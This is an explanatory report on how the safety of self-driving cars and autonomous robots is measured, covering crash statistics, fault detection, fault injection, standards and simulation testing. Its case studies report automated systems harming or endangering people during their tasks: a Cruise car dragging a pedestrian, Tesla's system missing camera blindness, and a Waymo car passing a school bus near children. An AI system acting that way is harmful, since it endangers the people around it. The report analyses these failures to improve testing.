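Developers do most of their early testing with a safety driver, so the results describe the car and the driver together. Driving 275 million supervised miles without a death shows only that λ × m is below the human death rate, where λ is the car's rate of deadly mistakes and m is the share of them the driver misses. If the driver catches nine mistakes in ten, the car alone could be ten times as deadly as a human driver. To show that the car alone is less deadly than a human driver, the developer would need 2.75 billion supervised miles without a death, and would also need to know m, which changes with the driver's attention.

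Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that supervised test cars in San Francisco had a crash rate similar to that of human drivers. This result is reassuring about how companies ran their tests, but it doesn't show how the cars would have performed without human supervision.

Some developers and regulators count disengagements, the occasions when a car's automated mode switches off, often because the driver takes over. A falling count may mean that the software is improving, that the company chose easier routes, or that its drivers became less cautious. An inattentive driver, like Uber's in the minutes before the Tempe crash, produces very few disengagements. If a company treats a low count as a goal, its drivers also have a reason to wait longer before they step in. Definitions also differ. California's rules cover only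 certain disengagements relevant to safety, while Waymo has used the word for all of them.

### Replaying an intervention

When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next. Developers try to find out by simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo did this:

1. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the driver took over, along with the recorded sensor data. They use the version that was running that day and simulate where it would have driven.
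2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would respond. The model includes a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate how severe the collision would be from its speed and angle and from what the car hit.

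The third step matters because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who turns out not to be crossing, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. If engineers simulated the car without the takeover and replayed the recorded path of the vehicle behind, that vehicle would run into the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

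Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million supervised miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and 2020. There were 18 actual contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. The simulations added 29 more, so counting only the actual contacts would have missed more than half. Five of the eight most severe contacts happened only in simulation, presumably because a safety driver had prevented them. Other road users had made mistakes in all eight.

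In simulation, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact. This is a good reason to distrust raw disengagement counts, since a company could halve them without preventing a collision.

Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. Their model gave each road user a single response, but real people react at different speeds, and a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a crash. Waymo's models are also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check them. And engineers can replay an intervention only if the safety driver made one, so they would miss a case where the car drifts towards a cyclist, the driver doesn't notice, and the cyclist swerves out of the way.

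### Waymo's record without a driver

Driverless miles avoid these problems, and Waymo has published data on more of them than any other company. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the five areas where it operates. In 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer with an inflated airbag, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death.

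The first of these results is based on about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between about 79% and 85%. The last is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. These ranges don't account for any error in the human crash rate.

The reductions vary by type of crash. The table covers crashes with any injury.

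| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle following another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

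The peer-reviewed version of this comparison covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo's cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares how driverless and human crashes divide among types. Its results are consistent with these findings, but it can't show how often either kind of driver crashes because it doesn't use mileage.

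Waymo produced the first two analyses itself, so an independent check is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with unreported crashes differently, by reading the description of each driverless crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 such Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

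Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

The two sets of results differ widely in some cities. In Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found a police-reportable crash rate 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on only two Waymo crashes. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. One reason for that gap is that they use different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo calculates that people driving where its cars drive in San Francisco would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the rate for the whole urban area at 1.27. Waymo's correction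 for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this difference. Most of the rest probably comes from the weight Waymo gives to the busy districts that its cars use most. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first human rate and about 47% below the second, so its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile by either comparison.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars crash less no matter who drives them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study that accounted for this, using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models.

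Empty cars are another possible source of bias, since nobody inside can be hurt. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. This can't explain the whole benefit, because airbags inflate in an empty Waymo too, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers is strong for the streets where they have driven. It doesn't cover motorways, which both Waymo and the IIHS left out, or snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities. It also doesn't cover other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage. And the human average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone, so a car could beat that average and still crash more often than a careful driver.

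### What the record can say about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car.) At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time, so Waymo's record is encouraging but only weak evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

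The larger total, 271 million miles, is also too small to show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in that distance. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, but its category of serious injuries and deaths contains only about three crashes, so at most three were fatal. If its cars were as deadly as human drivers, there would still be about a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

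Fewer deaths seem likely, given how far serious injuries have fallen. But a car could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people, and the cars haven't yet driven enough miles to rule one out.

### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

Tesla has far more miles than Waymo, but a driver is supposed to be watching during nearly all of them. Owners have driven over 6.5 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), including nearly 2 billion in 2025. Tesla's finance chief has reportedly called a car using it "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes.

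Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter asking NHTSA to examine these claims. In it, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal draw largely on a Reuters investigation to make four criticisms:

- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag inflated, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many of those are less severe.
- It compared its cars with all vehicles on US roads, which are much older on average and have fewer safety features.
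- It counted a crash against the system only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on data that cars send automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it.

All four would make the system look safer than it is. The senators also complain that Tesla withholds details of its crashes from the public and that NHTSA doesn't require any company to report its mileage. Without mileage, outsiders can't work out a crash rate.

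Tesla makes a more careful case in *Article 39*, a document supporting its request for exemptions from European rules. It compares supervised driving with manual driving in other Teslas that have active safety features, on the same class of road. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less common with the system on, depending on the class of road. This largely answers the first two criticisms, because the cars are similar and Tesla applies the same definition of a collision to both groups.

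The five-second rule could still distort such a comparison. If a driver takes over from a failing system and crashes ten seconds later, the crash would count as manual driving. That would lower the system's crash rate and raise the manual-driving rate it is compared with.

Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust these fleet results for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy and off when it gets hard. Over two billion miles, chance is unlikely to explain the results, but more miles wouldn't remove this kind of bias. Tesla also says that the driver's ability to take over contributes to the result. Its figures may well show that people using the system crash less than people driving by hand, but they can't show how safely the car would drive without supervision.

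The document also reports 793,000 miles of testing in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 3.8 such collisions per million miles, close to the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers. Those human crashes include many that the other driver caused, so the European result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

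### A robot maker with few hours

The same calculation applies to a small robot company, which has far less data. Suppose it runs ten delivery or legged robots for 2,000 hours each in a year, and nobody gets hurt. After those 20,000 hours, the injury rate could still be as high as 3/20,000, or one per 6,700 hours. The table shows how many injuries would be consistent with such records if the company then sold 1,000 robots that each worked 2,000 hours a year.

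| Testing without an injury | Highest injury rate still plausible | Injuries a year this would mean for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one robot for a year) | One per 670 hours | 3,000 |
| 20,000 hours (ten robots for a year) | One per 6,700 hours | 300 |
| 3 million hours (ten robots for 150 years) | One per million hours | 2 |

These are upper limits, not predictions. But the company can't tell from its clean test record whether its robots are harmless or will injure 300 people a year. If an operator with a stop button walked beside the robots, the test hours are even weaker evidence of how they would behave alone.

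Milder and more frequent events are easier to measure. If a robot falls once every 100 hours, the company needs 96 falls to measure the rate to within 20%, which takes 9,600 hours, or about half its year of testing. It can then find out fairly quickly whether a new version falls much less often. To estimate injuries from falls, it also has to know how often someone is standing close enough to be hit, which it can't measure at a test site with few people around.

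## Noticing faults and stopping safely without a human

When no human is watching, the machine has to notice faults and stop safely on its own. Developers can't drive long enough to encounter every rare fault, but they can create faults on purpose and check how the machine responds.

| Job | How a machine can do it | How a developer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that it has left its design conditions | Compare its position, speed and the weather with approved limits | Drive it across those limits, for example into artificial fog |
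| Detect a failed or blinded sensor | Compare sensors with each other and look for missing or frozen data | Unplug, cover or dazzle a sensor |
| Detect that its perception is unreliable | Measure how far a scene differs from the training data | Show it objects that engineers left out of training |
| Recognise that it has hit something | Combine data on acceleration, wheel movement and nearby objects | Drive it into dummies at different heights and angles |
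| Reach a minimal risk condition | Choose a stop that suits the fault and the surroundings | Trigger stops in awkward places, with dummies nearby |

Some of the conditions a vehicle is designed to operate in are easy to check. A robotaxi, for example, can compare its position with a map of approved streets. Fog is harder to assess because the car has to estimate visibility from camera images that the fog itself degrades.

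### Cross-checking sensors

A dead sensor is easy to detect because it sends nothing. A frozen camera is more dangerous, since it may keep sending a sharp picture of an empty road. Software can catch this by checking that the picture changes as the car moves. A camera facing a low sun can pass this check even though a stopped lorry may be invisible in its pictures.

Comparing different kinds of sensor can reveal such a problem:

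1. The software places the readings from each sensor on one map of the surroundings, for the same instant.
2. It looks for contradictions, such as a vehicle that the radar detects 60 metres ahead and the camera does not.
3. If the contradiction lasts longer than a set time, the software treats a sensor as unreliable. With two sensors it may not be able to tell which one is wrong, whereas with three it can follow the majority.
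4. The car slows down or stops, depending on which sensors still work.

The benefit depends on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss an object once in 100 times. If their misses are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 times. If a fifth of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as thick fog, both miss it about once in 480 times.

### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

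Perception can fail even when every sensor works. A neural network that classifies objects may confidently put something in one of its categories when it belongs in none of them. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify inputs that differ from the training data, so that the machine can respond more cautiously.

In one common method, engineers run the network on its training examples and record the internal numbers that it computes for each. They calculate the average of these numbers, μ, and a table of how they vary together, Σ. For a new scene with internal numbers x, the distance from the training data is:

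D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

If a single number describes the scene, D is how many standard deviations that number lies from the average. The engineers then set a threshold for D using ordinary driving data kept out of training, perhaps so that one normal scene in 1,000 exceeds it. Another method is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

Both methods detect unusual scenes, which are not always the dangerous ones. A lorry carrying a boat is unusual but easy to avoid, while a stopped car on a familiar motorway may look ordinary. A developer therefore has to count how often the network makes a serious mistake without triggering the detector, not just show that the detector can tell snow from sunshine.

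### A simpler checker

Engineers can also pair the main driving software with a much simpler program that has the power to overrule it:

1. The main software proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The checker tests the path against a few fixed rules. One rule might be that the car must always be able to stop before it reaches any occupied space.
3. If the path passes, the car follows it. If it fails, or if no path arrives in time, the checker commands a stop that engineers designed in advance.

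A car travelling at 30 mph on a dry road needs about 15.5 metres to stop, assuming a delay of 0.2 seconds and hard braking. The checker would therefore reject a path that leads into an object 12 metres ahead, whether the main software had classified the object as a pedestrian or a bicycle, or had failed to classify it. Volvo's automatic braking could have served as this check in Tempe, but Uber had switched it off.

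Because the checker is small, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a large neural network. But it needs its own access to sensor data, because if it gets its list of objects from the main software, it will miss any object the main software misses. It also needs a safe action to switch to, and braking hard may not be safe with a lorry behind.

### Hazards that AI models leave out

Some developers may prefer a second AI model as the checker. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a model with a narrow task leaves out hazards that it could otherwise report. Shin gave four language models 64 written descriptions of chest scans, each describing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. The models reported the second finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model,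 when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

The same model had reported the same finding when Shin asked a broader question, so the comparison distinguishes leaving a finding out from being unable to identify it. Larger models were not reliably better. In a later test of newer models, GPT-5 left out the second finding in every valid answer to a narrow instruction, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it at least 83% of the time.

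The evidence is weaker for driving. Shin wrote 36 driving scenarios from templates, told the models to report the status of the vehicle ahead, and found a smaller effect. The models read or described scenes but did not control a car, and two of the four tested models also scored the answers. A model that reported only on the vehicle ahead was also following its instructions. The result therefore doesn't show that robotaxis ignore hazards. It is more relevant to a robot that uses a general-purpose model to interpret camera images, since a model asked to find a red box might not mention a person lying beside it.

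Shin then had a second model reread 24 scan descriptions and look for anything the first model had left out. It caught all 24 omissions but also raised false alerts in three of 24 cases that contained no second hazard. Because there were so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in eight, and the true false-alert rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. A false alert takes up some of a radiologist's time, but one that stops a vehicle on a motorway creates a new danger.

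### Why most stops can be false

Because faults are rare, a detector that catches nearly all of them can still produce mostly false stops. Suppose a dangerous sensor fault occurs in one of every 100,000 minutes of driving, and the car stops whenever its detector raises an alarm. The table shows what would happen over a million minutes, or about 16,700 hours, at three assumed detector settings.

| Faults caught | False alarms in healthy driving | Faults missed | False stops | Share of stops that are genuine |
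|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | One per 1,000 minutes | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 95% | One per 10,000 minutes | 0.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 80% | One per 100,000 minutes | 2 | 10 | 44% |

With the most sensitive setting, a fleet with 1,600 cars on the road would make 96 false stops an hour. The least sensitive setting cuts false stops by 99% but misses 20 times as many faults.

The best setting depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false stop. With these numbers, the middle setting does the least harm if a missed fault is between 60 and 2,250 times as bad as a false stop. Above that range the most sensitive setting is best, and below it the least sensitive. A developer therefore needs to estimate the harm from false stops as well as from missed faults.

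False stops can cause harm. The robotaxi company Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles whose software could make them brake unexpectedly. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* says that a vehicle following closely could then hit the car from behind.

Developers can reduce false stops without making the detector less sensitive. If the car stopped only when two detectors at the most sensitive setting both raised an alarm, false stops would fall from 1,000 to one, and the pair would still catch 98% of faults. This again assumes that their mistakes are independent. The car can also respond in stages, slowing down at the first alarm and stopping only if the alarm persists. A false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds, but a real fault has more time to cause damage.

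### Teslas that did not detect their own blindness

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies only on cameras to detect the road and other traffic. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when conditions had degraded the cameras' view. US regulators are investigating whether that software works well enough.

The investigation described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) began in October 2024 with four crashes and about 2.4 million cars. When NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and 3,203,754 cars. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents.

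In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of those the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver watching the road might still have noticed the danger, but the system failed both to track the vehicle and to give a useful warning that its cameras were unreliable.

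Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, which it called direct photon counting, eliminated glare problems. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

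Nine crashes are few compared with the 6.5 billion miles owners have driven with the system, but most of those miles were probably in good visibility, and drivers may have prevented many other crashes. Tesla also told the agency that gaps in its data kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so the count may be too low.

The most recent official document in the case is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how soon after the alert it switches off. NHTSA also asks for counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms, and for any trade-offs Tesla observed when it made changes to reduce false braking. This information is needed to tell whether Tesla reduced false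 alarms but made the system miss more real hazards.

In 2024 Tesla also changed the alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is looking away is more likely to miss a silent alert. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied their effect on safety. The letter also lists public statements that could lead drivers to expect more than the system can do, including Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions".

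The engineering analysis could lead to a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). It also matters for Tesla's plans to run robotaxis, which have no driver to step in.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Detecting a fault is useful only if the machine then does something safe. Cruise's driverless cars rated their own faults on a scale of one to five, according to Cruise (2024), a filing that contains an outside investigation and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. A car with the mildest faults finished its shift. As the faults got worse, it returned to base under tighter limits, pulled over and parked, or used a backup system to slow down gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. If the faults were the most serious kind, it stopped quickly in its lane.

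The cars' response to a collision also depended on its severity. A car was meant to stay where it stopped after a severe collision, but could pull over to keep clear of traffic after a milder one. On 2 October 2023, a car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was, and dragged a pedestrian who was underneath it.

She was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car had no passengers, and nobody was watching it remotely.

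| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops on top of her |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
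| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

The software worked out the point of impact from the positions of objects it had tracked just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying so low and close that the car's laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It treated the collision as less severe and chose to pull over.

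A second error then set the car moving. It was already in the outermost lane and could have ended the manoeuvre at once, but the map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault in the usual sense, and concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and stopped to investigate.

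Two cruder checks did help. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, but it still braked because it detected something in the space ahead. Later it stopped the car because one wheel had turned differently from the others, though it did not detect that a person was the cause. Without that second check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent says in its summary that the collision may not have been avoidable. Stopping from 18.4 mph at 7 metres per second squared takes about 4.8 metres, which would have left the car only about a fifth of a second to start braking. The car's second movement is much easier to judge, because it had already stopped and there was no urgent need for it to move.

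Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait for remote staff and not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian. Waiting cars can block traffic, which had brought Cruise heavy criticism. Remote staff can also be slow to answer when many cars need help, as they were in the San Francisco power cut. But collisions are rare, so a short wait after each one would add little to congestion.

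Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), the company said a car with the new version would have stayed still. Cruise estimated that its collision software could lead to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it had driven just over five million miles by then. At those rates, the chance of such a crash in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so ordinary test driving would probably have missed the problem.

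### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection is a way to find such problems sooner. Engineers deliberately introduce a fault and record what the machine does:

1. They list what could go wrong, from a dead camera to delayed data, a wrong map or a slipping wheel.
2. They run the machine through an ordinary task in simulation, on a test bench or on a closed track.
3. They introduce one fault at a chosen moment, for example by replacing the camera's live picture with an old one.
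4. They measure how long the machine takes to detect the fault, which response it chooses, and whether it ends up somewhere safe.
5. They repeat the test at other speeds and places, with faults in combination, and with no fault at all to count false alarms.

Injecting faults lets engineers gather evidence much faster than waiting for faults to occur. If the detector catches all 300 injected faults, they can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that it misses fewer than about 1% of similar faults. But this result applies only to the kinds of fault and situations they tested. If all 300 tests involved a covered camera in daylight, they provide little evidence about whether the detector would notice glare at dusk.

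To reveal Cruise's problem in a test, engineers would have had to feed the software a wrong estimate, such as of where a collision had occurred, or drive the car into a dummy lying low in its path. Unplugging sensors would not have revealed it, because no sensor had failed. Engineers would also have had to keep the test running after the first stop. If they had ended it when the car reached zero speed, they would have recorded a success 0.05 seconds before the car began to drag the dummy.

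### Robots and drones that cannot simply stop

Safety engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine. They can cut its power at once, bring it to a controlled stop and then cut the power, or stop it and keep the power on. Cutting power suits many machines bolted to a floor, but a legged robot needs power to stay upright. If a 60-kilogram humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, it hits the ground with about as much energy as it would have running at 9 mph.

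A legged robot should usually crouch or sit before it switches off. It can do this only if its balance software and motors are working, and a fault in either may be the reason it is stopping. The maker therefore also has to test falls and keep people further away than the robot can reach when it topples. Testers should trigger stops in mid-step, on stairs and while the robot is carrying a load, because a stop that works on a flat floor may fail in those conditions.

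A drone that runs low on battery can't wait for help, so its software needs to keep track of a suitable landing place within reach throughout the flight. If a motor fails, a parachute may be the best option left.

Wheeled robots can usually stop without falling, but they may stop in the wrong place. A hospital robot that halts in a doorway during a fire could block the way out. Its maker can mark doorways and exits on the robot's map as places not to stop, and let it move slowly out of the way if its sensors still work. But moving can be more dangerous than staying put, as it was in the Cruise case. Before moving, the robot should check that nobody is touching it or lying in its path, and people should be able to push it aside.

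Robots and vehicles also need a planned response to losing contact with remote staff. Several robotaxi companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles often pull off the road when they cannot reach remote staff in time. As the office points out, this assumes that a car can pull over without the help it requested. A network failure could also leave hundreds of vehicles trying to pull over at once. Developers can test the planned response by cutting the connection at the worst moments, such as when a car is halfway through a junction or a drone is over a river with nowhere to land.

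### What robot safety standards require

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. The 2025 edition requires an emergency stop that a person can trigger and a protective stop that safety devices trigger automatically. It also specifies how reliable safety functions must be. Where people work near a robot, a company can make the robot keep far enough away to stop before touching anyone, or limit the force and pressure of any contact.

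Like the simple checker described above, these protections don't depend on the robot's main software understanding the scene, so they are well suited to learned software. But a force limit doesn't stop an arm from dropping a knife, and the standard mainly covers robot arms rather than machines that have to balance.

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch objects at home, carry people or help them walk. It requires makers to assess and reduce risks from wrong autonomous decisions, navigation errors and instability. It does not set a single figure for how rare a wrong decision must be, so makers must rely largely on their own risk assessments.

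The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that must actively balance to stay upright. A safety standard cannot treat loss of power as a safe state for these robots. The requirements may change before publication. In the meantime, a company buying a humanoid for its warehouse can ask the maker for recordings of what happens when the power fails, the balance software crashes or somebody presses the stop button while the robot is walking.

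## Choosing test situations and judging whether they are enough

A machine with no broken parts can still do something dangerous in a situation its developers never tried. Developers look for such situations through scenario-based testing. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes this as evaluating automated vehicles on representative and safety-critical traffic situations, not only on total mileage. A one-minute test can cover a situation that a fleet might encounter once in a million miles, but only if the developers think to include it.

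### From a description to a single run

Engineers usually describe a situation at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower car cuts in from the next lane". A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges, for example a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, so that a simulator can run it.

Suppose the cut-in has six parameters: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, the time the lane change takes, the wetness of the road and the height of the sun. With ten values each, there are a million possible runs. At a minute per run, one computer would need nearly two years and a thousand computers 17 hours. With two more parameters of ten values each, the thousand computers would need ten weeks for this one situation.

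Engineers can reduce the number of test runs by covering every pair of parameter values instead of every combination. For six parameters with ten values each, this takes at least 100 runs, and in practice a few more. But some faults appear only when three conditions coincide. Any three of these parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, so a set of 120 runs can cover at most 12% of them.

### Choosing which runs to do

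Engineers can sample test situations by frequency, so that each comes up as often as it does in real traffic. The share of runs that end in a crash then estimates the real crash rate, but nearly all the runs are uneventful. Engineers can instead sample by danger, choosing mostly small gaps and high closing speeds. This produces more failures, but they can't read a crash rate directly from the results.

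Developers can also let an algorithm search for failures, using the outcome of each run to make the next one harder. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the test car and learned to make it crash. In one crash, three vehicles boxed the car in from different sides. Developers can learn from such a crash, but someone has to judge whether it could plausibly happen and whether a good driver could have avoided it.

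### Making rare dangers common

Importance sampling combines the realism of the first method with the efficiency of the second. The simulator makes dangerous behaviour far more common than it is in real traffic, and engineers then give each crash less weight to compensate. If n runs are drawn from the altered traffic, the estimated crash rate is:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ Cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of that run's events in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the altered traffic.

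Suppose a very tight cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 real encounters, and engineers raise this to one in two test runs. Each crash after a tight cut-in then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the car crashes 50 times in 1,000 runs, always after a tight cut-in, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one crash per 100,000 encounters. With ordinary sampling, engineers would need about five million runs to see 50 crashes.

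The method works only if every event that could cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the altered traffic. It also gets harder over a long drive, because a run's weight is the product of the weights for every move by every vehicle, which can vary enormously. Feng and colleagues dealt with this by letting most of the traffic behave naturally and having only selected vehicles make hostile moves at selected moments. They trained the network to choose those moments using only time steps where a crash was possible, which meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps in the search for failures described above.

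On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the test car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the altered traffic as in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues needed an average of 91,000 runs in the altered traffic to estimate the car's crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million in natural traffic, so their method was about 2,100 times faster. For 25-kilometre drives, it was about 940 times faster.

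They also tested a real Lincoln running open-source driving software on two test tracks, while a computer generated the surrounding traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

### When the simulator is wrong

The main objection is that a simulator can produce precise results for traffic that differs from real traffic. Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that its results match those from their simulation of natural traffic. They built that simulation from recordings of real driving, but if it misrepresents how people drive, their faster method will reproduce the error.

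In the cut-in example, if tight cut-ins are three times as common as engineers assume, the true crash rate is three times their estimate, no matter how many runs they do. People may also behave differently around a robotaxi, for example by cutting in more boldly because they expect it to brake. Recordings of human drivers would not include this behavior.

Simulated sensors can be wrong too. A simulator may give the software an accurate list of nearby objects when glare would have blinded a real camera. Even on the test tracks, the surrounding traffic was virtual, so the Lincoln's sensors had no physical vehicles to detect or miss. Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. They list four more groups of conditions that a complete test should cover: road furniture and traffic rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, weather and light, and digital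 information.

Developers can check a simulator by repeating some of its runs on a closed track with dummies and real vehicles, then comparing when the car detected each object, when it braked and where it stopped. They can also compare the simulator's predictions with road data on events common enough to count, such as hard braking. If the simulator predicts 40 hard stops in 10,000 miles and the fleet records 80, its crash estimates are suspect. A match is some evidence that the simulator is accurate for ordinary driving, but it could still be wrong about how people behave in the last second before a crash.

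Few recordings exist of how people behave around legged or delivery robots, so the makers of these robots don't know p, the real-world probability in the formula. They can still use simulation to find failures, but they can't convert those failures into an injury rate with much confidence.

### Waymo and school buses

In most US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody inside supervising it approached the right side of such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and drove away along its left side. It passed close to children who were getting off. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*,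 Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible.

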